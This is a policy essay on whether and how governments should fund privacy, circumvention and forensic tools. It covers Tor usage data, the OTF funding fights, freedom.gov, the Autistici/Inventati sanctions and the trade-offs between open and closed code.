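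The safeguards RAND found also suit small projects better than popular ones. Some grantees vetted their users, trained them only in person or charged a high price. None of these is possible for a free VPN with 35 million monthly users. RAND's argument still applies to that VPN because similar VPNs exist, but it would be weaker for a tool with no substitute. Even onion services have alternatives, such as the anonymity network Freenet, where a 2022 investigation found child abuse material on 12% of 7,161 sites. Offenders could move to these if Tor dropped onion services, although some might find them harder to use.

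### What DRL checks and what it cannot see

DRL uses three safeguards, which DevTech Systems examined in 2022:

- **Choice of projects.** DRL funds tools designed for a specific human rights use, on the theory that criminals need different things.
- **Risk reviews.** DRL's staff assess the risk of illicit use before awarding a grant and review it every year.
- **Outside evaluations.** DRL periodically pays an independent organisation to check whether the safeguards work.

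DevTech found no major illicit use of the tools in its sample, and stakeholders considered DRL's safeguards the strongest in the field. DevTech supported DRL's theory that criminals prefer other tools with examples of criminals using mainstream apps such as WhatsApp or specialised commercial services such as EncroChat. The theory is plausible for an app that teaches activists about security, but less convincing for a VPN, which a fraudster and a journalist might both want for the same reason.

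The main weakness is that hardly anyone was looking for illicit use. DRL did not monitor how often it happened or require grantees to do so, and most grantees did not. DRL's definition of illicit use covered crimes and support for terrorist organisations, but grantees did not clearly understand the term. DRL's blank risk assessment form had no fixed scoring system, and DevTech could not see any completed assessments. DevTech's finding is therefore compatible with very different amounts of crime. A VPN with 35 million users would have 3,500 criminal users if the rate were 0.01% and 350,000 if it were 1%, and the operator might not notice either group.

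Closer monitoring could do more harm than good, because a log that identifies criminals would also identify dissidents. One grantee told DevTech that if someone used its app to reach illicit material, "we will have no way of knowing". One exception is the project that protects websites from attack, which chooses the sites it accepts and so can turn away a criminal site without monitoring what anyone reads.

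As a partial solution, RAND also recommended in 2015 that DRL ask grantees to document any illicit use they learned about, and that it pay for research on the kinds of traffic that pass through privacy tools in general. Neither step requires a fund to know what any particular person does online. Seven years later, DRL still did not require grantees to report illicit use.

### How people use Tor

The best available estimate of the balance between harmful and beneficial use of one tool, Tor, comes from *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020). The researchers collected data for most of 2019 from entry nodes, the first relays that Tor users connect to. A user's address is visible to the entry node and shows roughly which country they are in. The researchers estimated the share of each country's users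 who visited onion services each day, and counted this as probable harmful use and visits to the ordinary web through Tor as probable beneficial use.

On average, about 6.7% of a country's Tor users connected to onion services on a given day. The share was 7.8% in countries that Freedom House rates "free", 6.7% in "partly free" countries and 4.8% in those rated "not free".

These averages give a small country as much weight as a large one. Co-author Lindner notes in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that some small free countries, such as New Zealand and Liechtenstein, had unusually high shares. But the pattern was similar among the countries with the most Tor users. The United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had somewhat higher shares, while most users in Iran, Russia and China went to the ordinary web.

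The estimate measures only where people went. Some onion services are harmless or valuable, such as those that newsrooms run to receive leaks, and a hacker can use Tor to attack an ordinary website. The study also can't show how much crime would disappear without Tor. A small share may still include many people. If a network has 2 million daily users and 5% of them visit onion services, that is 100,000 people, and even a few thousand of them looking for child abuse material would be a grave problem.

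The most useful finding for public funding is that Tor's benefits go disproportionately to people under repressive governments, while more of the probable harm occurs in the free countries that pay for it. A legislature may accept that trade, but its own police will probably object. A fund could reduce the harm by paying for the parts of Tor that get people past censorship and leaving onion services to other donors, though this would weaken some protection for newsrooms and their sources.

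### What AI changes

Signal remains secure when an enemy reads its code, because its security depends on secret keys. A detector, however, works partly because the person trying to avoid it does not know exactly what it looks for.

Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) explain in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that the more accessible a deepfake detector becomes, the more easily forgers can get around it. A forger with a copy of the trained model can calculate which small changes to a fake would lower its detection score, make them, and repeat until the fake passes. Developers train some image generators in much the same way, against a detector built for the purpose.

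A forger who can only submit clips to a website learns less, but can still try many versions. If each altered version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes would be 23% after five attempts and 92% after fifty. Limiting free checks would help, though a state could get around the limit by opening many accounts.

Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that there was no single best way to share detectors, but they relied on workshops and comments from ten experts and did not measure how much public detectors help forgers. Forgers may not need the help yet, since existing detectors already miss many fakes after ordinary compression. Still, a government with its own engineers would probably gain more from the newest detector's trained model than a reporter would, because the reporter only needs to know whether something is fake.

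A detector that runs on a journalist's own laptop keeps unpublished footage private, but anyone who gets the software can copy the model and practise evading it. A fund could provide an older model for private use and keep the newest one with trusted analysts. Journalists would then have to choose between a more private check and a more accurate one.

Spyware makers can also learn from public tools. They can abandon servers that appear on published lists. They can also infect a test phone, run the Mobile Verification Toolkit on it, and change anything the software finds. An AI detector that looked for unusual behaviour could help them even more, because it would reveal traces nobody had yet listed. Amnesty found that the new NoviSpy had protections against expert detection, which is consistent with this but does not show that its makers learned them from a public tool.

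However, publishing the traces has a lasting benefit. A spyware maker can change its next attack but usually can't remove traces from existing phone backups, so laboratories everywhere can use the published list to find earlier victims. Replacing servers also takes the maker time and money. On balance, publication probably helps defenders more than spyware makers if the laboratory first warns the victims it knows about and finishes searching for others. It would be worth studying how quickly spyware makers adapt to published lists, because the answer could change this judgement.

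Open-weight AI models are available to everyone, including the developers of surveillance tools such as Qianyue. A ministry with its own servers can run a much larger model than an activist with a cheap phone, so the weights themselves probably help the state more.

But RAND's question about alternatives matters here too. Governments can already download good models, so a public grant for an app that runs one privately on a phone gives the police very little, since they don't need to hide their prompts from the government. A grant to build a tool that links anonymous accounts or matches faces in crowds would be riskier. Activists might use it to identify violent police officers, but the police could use it on protesters with hardly any changes, and the police have many more photographs to search.

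Open code also makes it easier to produce a convincing fake of a defensive tool. DevTech considered whether someone might copy a funded app to collect people's data. One grantee thought this unlikely because its network was slower than an ordinary VPN. Slow speeds might discourage someone who wanted to sell the copy, but they would not deter police setting a trap for dissidents. Closing the code would not prevent such traps, since a fake may need little more than the real tool's name and logo.

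### Haystack and the cost of secrecy

Haystack was a censorship circumvention tool that the American programmer Austin Heap announced during Iran's 2009 protests. Heap said it would disguise forbidden browsing as visits to innocent websites and give its users complete security. In March 2010, the State Department issued a special licence to distribute it in Iran, and Voice of America (VOA) described the licence as close to a seal of approval. Journalists praised Haystack, and the campaign group Avaaz gave it $50,000.

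Almost nobody outside the project had seen the program. Evgeny Morozov reports in *Great Internet Freedom Fraud* (2010) that when security experts asked for a copy, Heap told them that releasing it would endanger the project. Morozov, who had publicly doubted Heap's claims, eventually obtained a copy and gave it to the security specialist Jacob Appelbaum. The program could not get through Iran's firewall, and its flaws were so severe that Morozov would not describe them, in case doing so helped the government find people who had tested it.

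The digital rights advocate Danny O'Brien described what happened first-hand on his blog, Oblomovka, in September 2010. Heap had said he was shutting down Haystack's servers while the team fixed the problems. Two days later, O'Brien watched Appelbaum use Haystack through those servers while Heap insisted on the phone that this was impossible. People in Iran had also shared unofficial copies, so the developers did not know how many users they had or how to warn them. The lead developer resigned, and the project collapsed.

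Nobody showed that Iran had arrested anyone because of Haystack, and Morozov thought the project had recruited only a few dozen testers. The case is also extreme, since the team was inexperienced and made promises it could not keep. But it shows that secrecy can protect a tool from criticism without protecting its users. In July 2009, more than a year before the collapse, O'Brien had urged Heap to get an independent audit. An auditor could have examined the code in confidence, so the supposed danger of publishing it was no reason to refuse an audit.

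O'Brien concluded that open and closed tools both need independent audits. Publishing code makes inspection possible, but volunteers may never look at a small project. Supporters of closed tools, including the circumvention tool Ultrasurf, have since pressed Washington to fund them, so O'Brien's conclusion still matters for public funding.

### AI-found flaws in open code

Open code now attracts much more inspection than many developers can handle. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also notes that since April, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them.

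Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, an open-source program for transferring data that has billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an early wave of reports that AI had made up, with functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. The reports that followed were much better but still came in large numbers. Many were duplicates, because several people had run the same AI tools, and many described real bugs that were not security problems.

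Each report takes hours or days to assess, and few include a fix. Once developers have confirmed a flaw, repairing it is usually quick, so the shortage is mainly of people who can decide which reports matter. GitHub and Microsoft tried to help in a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). At a working day per report, the average of 16 or 17 per project would still keep one developer busy for more than three weeks.

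Many privacy tools have only a few developers, who must also monitor the larger programs they build on. Tor Browser, for example, is a modified version of Firefox. *New Release* (duncan, 2026) reports that for the October 2026 release, the team reviewed and dealt with more than 270 issues about Firefox changes that might harm users' privacy or security. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from a group of computer scientists that AI coding tools can add to such work by producing more changes for people to review, while many open-source projects lack reliable funding for maintenance.

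A missed flaw can remove a tool's protection entirely. *Tor Browser flaw lets websites uncover users' IP addresses* (Mann, November 2026) described how a malicious website could make the browser connect directly to an attacker's server, revealing the visitor's real internet address, which Tor is meant to hide. A government that ran such a site, or broke into one that dissidents read, could use the address to look for the visitor.

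AI has also made it harder to keep a flaw secret while developers repair it. Developers normally agree on an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes the details. But in an open project, the repair may appear in the public code before most people have installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn clues like this into working attacks. People who update slowly are then in the most danger. Many of the African human rights defenders in Ilori's survey had old devices and expensive data, so a fix may take weeks to reach them.

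This is a weak reason to close the code. A state can also reverse-engineer a compiled program, and can use AI to do it, while outside volunteers would find it harder to contribute fixes. Attackers need only one serious flaw that developers have missed, but a fix can eventually protect everyone who installs it. Which side gains more from AI therefore depends largely on whether the developers have enough time and help.

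EFF's Cooper Quintin argues in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026) that open-source projects need money and people, and that companies should contribute both. Public funders could easily make matters worse by paying for AI scans and sending developers the raw results. They should also pay for someone to check the findings, write the fixes and help users install them. OTF's security audits are a useful start, but an audit every few years can't keep up with attackers who can scan the code every day.

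### Full release, delayed release and vetted access

A fund doesn't have to choose one level of openness for everything it supports, or even for every part of one tool.

| Approach | Who gets the tool | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone at once | Outsiders can check, repair and reuse it | Adversaries can study it immediately |
| Delayed release | Selected groups, then everyone | Defenders get a head start | The public version may be out of date |
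| Vetted access | Approved groups only | Adversaries learn less | Lesser-known activists may be left out, and copies can leak |

Releasing all the code suits messengers, VPNs and the software that extracts data from phones. Their protection should still work if an enemy reads the code, and people at risk have good reason to distrust a government-funded program that nobody else can inspect. Some details must still stay secret, such as which website each CenShaper server imitates.

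*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* recommends publishing research on deepfake detectors immediately, sharing the code privately with selected groups, and releasing it to everyone 6 to 12 months later. By then, a detector might miss many current fakes, since Richings and colleagues found that detectors performed worse on fakes only about six months newer. Forgers would also gain less from studying it, but researchers could still use it to check the developers' claims.

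Developers can reasonably keep the details of a flaw private while they prepare a repair. They should then release the repair quickly, because users remain exposed until they can install it, and an AI agent may already be finding clues to the flaw in the code.

Vetted access makes most sense for the newest detectors and for spyware traces that investigators are still using to find victims. Deciding whom to trust is difficult. A well-known newspaper can prove its identity more easily than a student group in Belgrade, although the students may be in greater danger. A list of approved activists would also be useful to the police. Approving regional organisations such as the SHARE Foundation would avoid much of the difficulty and risk, because activists could go to a group they already know without registering with a foreign government.

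Haystack's unofficial copies show how hard it is to control software after it leaves the developer's computer. If the detector needs to stay secret, analysts should keep it on their own machines and have people send them files. They then have to protect those files, and the senders have to trust the analysts. Before anyone at risk relies on the service, independent auditors should be able to inspect both the secret software and how the analysts handle the files.

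## Can a government that pays for the tools control or discredit them?

A government can influence a defensive tool without changing its code by replacing the people who choose which tools get money, ending the funding, or redirecting the programme to a different purpose. People can also lose trust in a tool because a government paid for it, even if that government never interfered. American programmes provide at least one case of each, and the cases differ considerably in how much harm they did and what limited it.

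### The fight over OTF and Ultrasurf

Michael Pack, a conservative documentary filmmaker nominated by President Trump, took over USAGM in June 2020. Within two weeks he dismissed OTF's chief executive, Libby Liu, and replaced its board. Liu had already announced her resignation and warned that lobbyists wanted Pack to move some of OTF's money to a few closed-source circumvention tools.

The best known of those tools was Ultrasurf, which Falun Gong practitioners had developed to get past China's firewall. Its advocates included Michael Horowitz, whose suggestion to Frank Wolf had started the policy in 2008. They reasonably complained that OTF spread its money over dozens of projects, many at an early stage, while Ultrasurf already worked and could have served far more people if someone had paid for the servers. They also argued that publishing its code would help Chinese censors block it.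 OTF's later Surge and Sustain Fund, which pays the running costs of working tools, partly addresses the first complaint.

Opponents objected that dissidents using a closed-source tool have to trust its developers' claims that it is safe. In 2012 Jacob Appelbaum, then at the Tor Project, had published an analysis that disputed Ultrasurf's claims of anonymity and described ways to identify its users. Ultrasurf's developers rejected the analysis. Tor was competing for the same public money, so neither side was neutral. As with Haystack, a confidential audit could have tested the developers' claims.

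Pack's lawyers argued that US law let the head of USAGM choose the boards of the organisations the agency funded. A federal judge found that argument persuasive in early July, but an appeals court blocked the takeover later that month while the case continued. In October a District of Columbia court ruled that OTF's original board was still the lawful one, because the power Pack relied on covered the broadcasters but not OTF.

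OTF kept its board, and the courts stopped Pack from running the organization, but he still halted most of its work. USAGM held back nearly $20 million, and in August OTF told 49 of its 60 projects to stop work. Meanwhile, USAGM supported Ultrasurf through its own internet freedom office. Pack resigned in January 2021 at the request of the new president, Joe Biden.

This came close to capture, in which a fund comes to serve the interests of its funder, a political faction or a favoured grantee. Ultrasurf may well have deserved some money, but its supporters tried to get it by changing who made the decision instead of asking for a fair test against other tools.

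Congress responded by writing the Open Technology Fund (OTF) into law. According to OTF's 2025 complaint, USAGM's chief executive cannot suspend OTF or bar it from funding unless three-quarters of an advisory board agree. That safeguard was weaker in practice, because every member of the board lost their seat in January 2025.

### The 2025 cuts

Kari Lake, a senior adviser running much of USAGM under delegated powers, ended OTF's grant by letter on 15 March 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed an executive order telling the agency to shrink to the minimum the law required. He signed a law the same day as Lake's letter that kept OTF's funding at the previous year's level. In the letter, Lake's only reason was that the award "no longer effectuates agency priorities", and she made no complaint about OTF's work.

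OTF sued five days later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Open Technology Fund v. Lake* follows the case from there.

| Date | What happened | What it meant for the money |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | USAGM withdrew the termination | The judge still had to order daily progress reports on March's $655,508 |
| April to June 2025 | USAGM withheld three monthly payments | OTF was short of about $2.1 million in operating funds |
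| 20 June 2025 | First injunction | USAGM had to pay the arrears, then monthly operating funds until September |
| 25 November 2025 | Second injunction | USAGM had to release the money for OTF's projects |
| 26 March 2026 | Summary judgment for OTF | The judge held that the continued withholding broke the law |
| 24 July 2026 | Both sides told the court that OTF had received its 2025 appropriation | Only the formal final judgment remained |

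OTF won at nearly every stage of its lawsuit, but the case still took 16 months. The first injunction kept staff paid but did little for the projects. In October 2025, after the fiscal year had ended, USAGM still held $25.1 million, or 58% of that year's appropriation.

In its complaint, OTF predicted a much worse outcome if the termination stood. It said it would have to end 149 project contracts worth more than $71 million and all its agreements with VPN providers. The termination lasted only 12 days, so this prediction was never tested, and OTF made it while asking a judge for urgent help.

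The actual damage was less visible. From 28 January to 11 March 2025, the State Department ordered OTF to pause work under their joint agreement on VPN running costs. By November, OTF could not answer emergency requests through its Rapid Response Fund, and new applications were still unfunded. It had about $8 million uncommitted, but could not safely spend it on new projects without knowing when more would arrive. A payment the following July could not help a newsroom that was under attack that autumn.

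OTF had an unusually strong legal position because Congress had named it in a statute and set the amount of its funding. USAGM argued that the case was a contract dispute that belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money after the fact. Judge Royce Lamberth disagreed, so he could order the agency to keep paying.

Most DRL and USAID grantees had no such law to rely on. The administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of USAID's programmes. There seems to be no public list of which internet freedom grants survived. Attack of the Fanboy's *US quietly launches freedom.gov to bypass European content laws* relays a Guardian report of a major rollback of the State Department's internet freedom programme, but this is thin, second-hand evidence.

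Bloomberg Law's *State Department Hit With Grant Breach Lawsuit in Claims Court* (2026) reports that several former grantees sued the State Department and USAID on 17 March 2026. They say the agencies ended their grants on the orders of inexperienced staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and that the rules do not allow suspensions on policy grounds. Their case is in the claims court, where USAGM had wanted OTF's case heard. Even if they win, they will probably receive compensation, and they may have dismissed their staff long before then.

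Congress has since set a minimum for internet freedom funding in 2026. This protects the total, but the State Department can meet the minimum by paying entirely different groups.

### freedom.gov and European speech rules

In January 2026 a page appeared at freedom.gov with the words "Freedom is coming." Reuters reported, in a story carried by MTV Lebanon, that the State Department was building a portal to let people in Europe and elsewhere see content their governments had banned, including alleged hate speech and terrorist propaganda. One source said officials had discussed a VPN function that would make users appear to be in the United States.

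A Fox News report posted on radio station WFMD's website describes a finished open-source app with anonymity protections, due within weeks and intended for Europe as well as countries such as China and Iran. In August, The New World's *Trump’s Freedom website is a let-down* found that the Freedom site still did not work.

Supporters can argue that if Iranians have a right to read what their government forbids, British and German people should have it too. The British campaign group Free Speech Union's *US launches free speech portal to help UK and EU citizens* welcomed the project and noted that the UK government had said it would back its regulator if the regulator moved to restrict access to X. European authorities do remove a lot of material. Deccan Chronicle's *US Plans Online Portal To Bypass Content Bans in Europe and Elsewhere* reports that in 2024 Germany issued 482 removal orders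 over content it judged to support or incite terrorism, and had providers take down 16,771 items.

Critics see the portal as interference in the laws of allied democracies. Kenneth Propp, a former State Department official who worked on European digital rules, told Reuters that Europeans would see it as an attempt to frustrate their national laws. Elected parliaments made those laws, and people can challenge them in independent courts, while Iranians have no such way to challenge their government's filters. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't prove that every European removal of content is justified.

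Any VPN that gets an Iranian student to a blocked news site will also get a German to banned propaganda, and Europeans can already buy one. So freedom.gov would probably add little to what Europeans can read. It may have a larger effect on other tools, because governments that call circumvention tools instruments of American policy could point to a US government site, and European governments may be less willing to share the cost of a programme they believe is aimed at them.

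Running the service also gives a government more influence than paying someone else to run it. The source who mentioned the VPN function said the site would not track its users. Publishing the app's code would let outsiders check the app, but not what its servers record.

### The Global Engagement Center settlement

The freedom.gov project would help people reach speech that other governments restrict. Critics of an earlier State Department programme, however, complained that money meant to counter foreign propaganda had helped suppress speech in the United States.

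The State Department's Global Engagement Center worked against disinformation from foreign states and terrorist groups until it closed in December 2024. A year earlier, the state of Texas and two conservative American outlets, the Daily Wire and the Federalist, had sued the department. They objected to its support for organisations such as NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate how reliable news sites are. Advertisers can use such ratings to decide where to spend, so a poor rating may reduce an outlet's income. The plaintiffs said the government had in effect paid to suppress domestic journalism, in breach of the First Amendment.

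The Center's defenders replied that its grants were for work on foreign influence, and NewsGuard said that its ratings of American sites were separate and independent. Ordering a platform to remove an article is different from paying a company that, in another part of its business, rates the article's publisher. But the critics also had a point, because public money helps the whole company, and a tool built to spot Russian disinformation can also be used on a local paper.

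The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden State Department’s Alleged Social Media Censorship* announced a settlement in April 2026. The judge had refused to dismiss the case and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence, but they had not yet proved their claims at trial. The department was supposed to defend the government, but in its announcement it agreed with the plaintiffs. The settlement therefore shows how completely the government's position had changed, but it is poor evidence of what the Center did.

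The dispute matters most for deepfake forensics. A detector that helps a Mexican reporter check a video of a governor can also label a video of an American candidate as fake. If a platform then hides the video, the candidate's supporters will ask who paid for the detector. Messaging apps and VPNs carry less of this risk because they aren't used to evaluate content.

### The sanctions on Autistici/Inventati

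The 2026 shutdown of Autistici/Inventati after a US terrorist designation matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the United States as a funder of private communication, although the case did not involve a grant. The Italian volunteer collective had provided activists with free email, blogs, mailing lists and other privacy services since 2001. Reddick (2026), in *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*, counts about 16,000 email addresses, 1,500 websites, 5,500 mailing lists and 10,000 blogs.

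On 26 August 2026 the US government put the collective on its sanctions list as a Specially Designated Global Terrorist. The listing is an administrative decision under a 2001 executive order, not a criminal conviction, and is separate from the better-known list of foreign terrorist organisations. The US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* accuses the collective of giving technological support to terrorism by serving "Antifa cells" and other violent extremists, including the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the European Union also lists as a terrorist group.

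The State Department said that left-wing groups had used the services to plot attacks. It cited sabotage of European railways and energy systems, and bombings of crisis pregnancy centres in the United States. A department fact sheet, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, named Rose City Antifa in Portland as one American user. The department did not accuse the group of organising any attack.

Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) rejects the accusation. It says the association had always met its legal obligations and that Italian courts cleared it in every earlier case over what users did with its services.

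The sanctions worked in Italy even though they had no direct legal force there. They bar Americans from dealing with the collective, and Treasury can penalise violations without proving intent. Foreign banks that handle significant transactions for a listed group risk losing the accounts they need for dollar payments. *General License No. 36* (2026), issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, gave everyone until 25 September to wind down their dealings.

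Most didn't wait that long. On 28 August the American registry that manages .org addresses suspended the collective's domain, although the collective noted that the registry had not publicly said it was acting on the sanctions. The collective's Italian bank, Banca Etica, suspended its account the same day while condemning the political use of sanctions. On 6 September the collective announced that it would close because its work could now bring legal and financial trouble to anyone connected with it.

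European institutions have since pushed back, but too late to save the service. *Europa ist schutzlos gegen willkürliche US-Sanktionen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Dutch police seized one of the collective's servers in Amsterdam at American request and copied its data. On 1 December it was still undecided whether US prosecutors would get the copy. The Dutch government said it was critical of the listing, which it called "unusual". *AI ODV wins court case vs Banca Etica* (Keep the Internet free, 2026) reports that a court in Pisa ordered Banca Etica on 20 November to reopen the account, and that the bank said it would not appeal.

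EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the United States has treated general-purpose communication tools as material support for terrorism, and that other hosts and privacy services could be next. Treasury would answer that the collective differed from an ordinary host. It says the collective served only vetted users who shared its politics, which would make it harder for the collective than for Signal to claim it didn't know what its users were doing. The collective confirms that it chose projects that fit its principles, but that does not show that it knew of any planned attack, and Treasury's announcement gives no evidence that it did.

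Vetting users creates a problem for small grantees. RAND counted vetting among the safeguards that keep criminals away from a tool, but Treasury used it to tie a provider to its users. Choosing whom to help may therefore reduce abuse of a service while making the service more likely to be blamed for what its users do.

European money would not have been enough to protect the collective either. A grantee in Milan or Berlin may still depend on a .org address, PayPal and a bank that needs dollars. The US government has paid for encrypted messaging for dissidents abroad, but it can also cut off a provider of encrypted email within days, without a judge's prior approval. Listed groups can petition Treasury for removal, but a volunteer host could easily lose all its users before it got an answer.

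### Tor's military origins and Levine's critique

People have been suspicious of Tor for years because of the US government's role in it. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory invented onion routing, the method Tor uses, in the 1990s to protect government communications. One of them, Paul Syverson, then designed Tor with Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson.

The journalist Yasha Levine made the fullest case against Tor in his book *Surveillance Valley* (2018). Using correspondence obtained through freedom of information requests, he argued that Tor's staff worked closely with their government funders and that the project served American foreign policy. He thought activists were wrong to see it as a weapon against the state. He also reported that Tor had told government contacts about a weakness before it told the public.

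Tor's defenders reply that the project has never hidden this money and publishes its accounts. They say that Tor contains no back door, or hidden way in, and that its developers would refuse to add one. They also point out that the navy would have good reason to want the public to use its invention. If only naval officers used the network, any connection from it would identify the user as a naval officer, just as an app that only activists use identifies its users as activists.

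Other evidence fits Tor's account better than a secret back door. In a presentation leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2013, the National Security Agency complained that it could identify only a very small fraction of Tor users. In 2014 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University attacked the network, and a US court later confirmed that the Defense Department had funded their research and that the FBI had obtained results from it. A government with a back door would have had less need for these efforts. One agency may have hidden a back door from the others, but the simplest reading is that some parts of the US government were paying to build Tor while others were trying to break it.

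Telling a funder about a security flaw early is more troubling. Developers often share flaws privately while they prepare a fix, but a government that also spies on people could exploit the flaw before the fix is released.

### What public code and audits can answer

Suspicion of government-backed encryption has some basis. From 2019 to 2021, the FBI secretly ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service that it marketed to criminals through informants, and read the messages. ANOM's targets were organised crime groups, but a dissident who has heard of it may reasonably have doubts about any American-funded messenger.

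Publishing an app's code is a good safeguard against one specific risk, that the app contains a back door. Anyone can search the code for one, including experts in Russia or China who have a strong motive to find it. This only helps if the published code matches the app on people's phones, so careful projects make their builds reproducible, which lets outsiders compare the two much as they can with Maple AI's server. ANOM's back door would have been much harder to hide if the app had had public code and reproducible builds.

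A back door can be hidden even in open-source code. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund found one in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems use. A contributor had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, then hid part of the attack in test files. Freund noticed because logins were taking about half a second too long. Because the code was open, he could trace the cause within days, but no audit had caught the back door, and a slightly faster one might have lasted for years.

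ZunZuneo, a Twitter-like service for Cubans, involved a different kind of deception, which a code audit would probably have missed. The Associated Press revealed in 2014 that USAID had paid a contractor to build the service, which sent text messages to Cuban phones from 2010 to 2012 and had about 40,000 users at its peak. The contractor used foreign companies to hide the American role. The plan was to attract people with messages about football, music and weather, and later to introduce political messages that might bring crowds onto the streets. The operators also collected data on users' political leanings.

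USAID said that the programme was lawful and "discreet" rather than covert, and that it gave Cubans a way to talk freely. Many probably enjoyed it for that reason, but they could not weigh the risk of using an American political project because nobody had told them it was one. The software did what it promised, so to find that risk an auditor would have had to ask who owned the company, who could see the data and what the owner planned to do next.

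Other governments can also cite ZunZuneo as a real case when they try to discredit American technology. If a Cuban official calls the next messaging app a USAID plot, the claim may be wrong, but it will not sound absurd.

### Laws against foreign funding

Even an audit that proves a tool harmless does not protect its developer from prosecution for working with the funder. Russia has required groups that receive foreign funds and engage in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents" since 2012. Since 2015 its prosecutors have also been able to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", after which taking part in its work can lead to prison. In February 2024 they applied this label to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, another USAGM grantee.

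Laws restricting foreign funding have spread. Georgia passed one in 2024 that made organisations register if more than 20% of their income came from abroad, and in 2025 it began requiring government approval for foreign grants. China bars domestic groups from taking money from foreign nonprofits that have not registered with the police or filed to carry out temporary activities.

Governments defend these rules as transparency, and democracies have them too. The United States has required agents of foreign principals to register since 1938. A state has a fair interest in knowing who pays for political campaigns, as ZunZuneo shows. Russia's law goes much further. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022) that it violated freedom of association, partly because the authorities could apply it broadly and the penalties were severe.

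The danger is greatest for the local trainers, translators and forensic analysts a programme most needs, because they sign contracts and appear in bank records. Someone who downloads a free VPN has not usually received a grant, although having the app may be risky for other reasons. Egyptian courts convicted 43 employees of US-funded groups in 2013 and acquitted nearly all of them at a retrial, but not until 2018.

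Refusing foreign money does not reliably protect people. Since 2022, Russia has been able to label someone a foreign agent for being under "foreign influence", even if they have never received money from abroad.

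## Why should governments pay, when companies, donors and regulators could act?

Government money can endanger a grantee, so a legislature needs a reason to spend it when others might act instead. The usual reason is that many defensive tools are public goods. One more person can use a public good at almost no extra cost, and its supplier cannot easily exclude people who haven't paid. Open-source code fits both conditions well. People at risk are also too few, and often too poor, to attract many companies.

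Suppose a security audit costs $50,000 and is worth $1 to each of a tool's 200,000 users. The audit is worth four times its price, but users benefit whether or not they pay, so the auditor would probably collect much less than $50,000 from them. Spyware research has the same problem on a larger scale. When a laboratory finds a new exploit on one student's iPhone and Apple repairs the flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, and none of them pays the laboratory.

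The argument is weaker for services with running costs. A VPN operator can cut off people who don't pay, and an analyst who spends a day on one phone can't spend that day on another. Subsidizing these services is closer to aid, and the case for it depends on the users being poor or in danger. The argument also doesn't show that the money has to come from a government, since a foundation can pay for a public good too.

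### Three objections

Public money may displace private money. If a $1 million grant leads other donors to withdraw $400,000, the tool gains only $600,000. Public funding for VPNs may also replace what users would have spent themselves. About 18% of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's first survey already had a circumvention tool, and a free one might only have saved some of them the cost of a subscription.

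The American cuts of 2025 are a rough test of whether public grants had been keeping private donors away. If they had, those donors should have stepped in when the grants stopped. A grant proposal, *Using Zcash in an internet freedom crowdfunding campaign*, put the losses at tens of millions of dollars and said that 150 projects might close. The campaign it sought money for distributed $174,536 in 2026, about 0.7% of what USAGM was still withholding from OTF in October 2025. Other donors may have given more quietly, or waited to see what the courts would do. Still, there is little sign that public grants had been holding back much private money.

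Taxpayers may also object that their government owes more to them than to people abroad. The 2026 minimum for US internet freedom programmes is about 23 cents per American resident, but even a small sum needs a justification. Some of the benefits stay at home, because security fixes protect taxpayers' phones and some of the exiles whom foreign police harass live in the countries that pay. But nearly all the benefits of a VPN subsidy for Iran go to Iranians, so its supporters have to defend it as foreign aid, in competition with food and vaccines. Existing evaluations do not measure outcomes well enough for that comparison.

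The third objection is that governments that buy surveillance technology are not credible protectors. In 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, a company whose spyware Citizen Lab had found on European journalists' phones. Publishing a tool's code can reassure people about back doors, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. A laboratory that depended on federal grants might hesitate to report that a federal agency had infected a reporter's phone. That is a good reason for such a laboratory to have several funders, some of them private.

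### What companies already provide

Apple has sent spyware warnings to users in more than 150 countries since 2021. No laboratory could match this reach, because Apple can look for signs of attack across its own systems without waiting for anyone to ask. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) describes another round of warnings that began in late October. One recipient, the Turkey-based journalist Ragıp Soylu, had already received two that year. The warnings may help people protect themselves, but they evidently don't make attackers give up.

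Apple does not explain what triggered a warning or who was responsible, because doing so could help attackers avoid detection. A warning also means only that someone probably tried to break in. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) reports that forensic checks by civil society groups confirmed infections among people warned in India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia.

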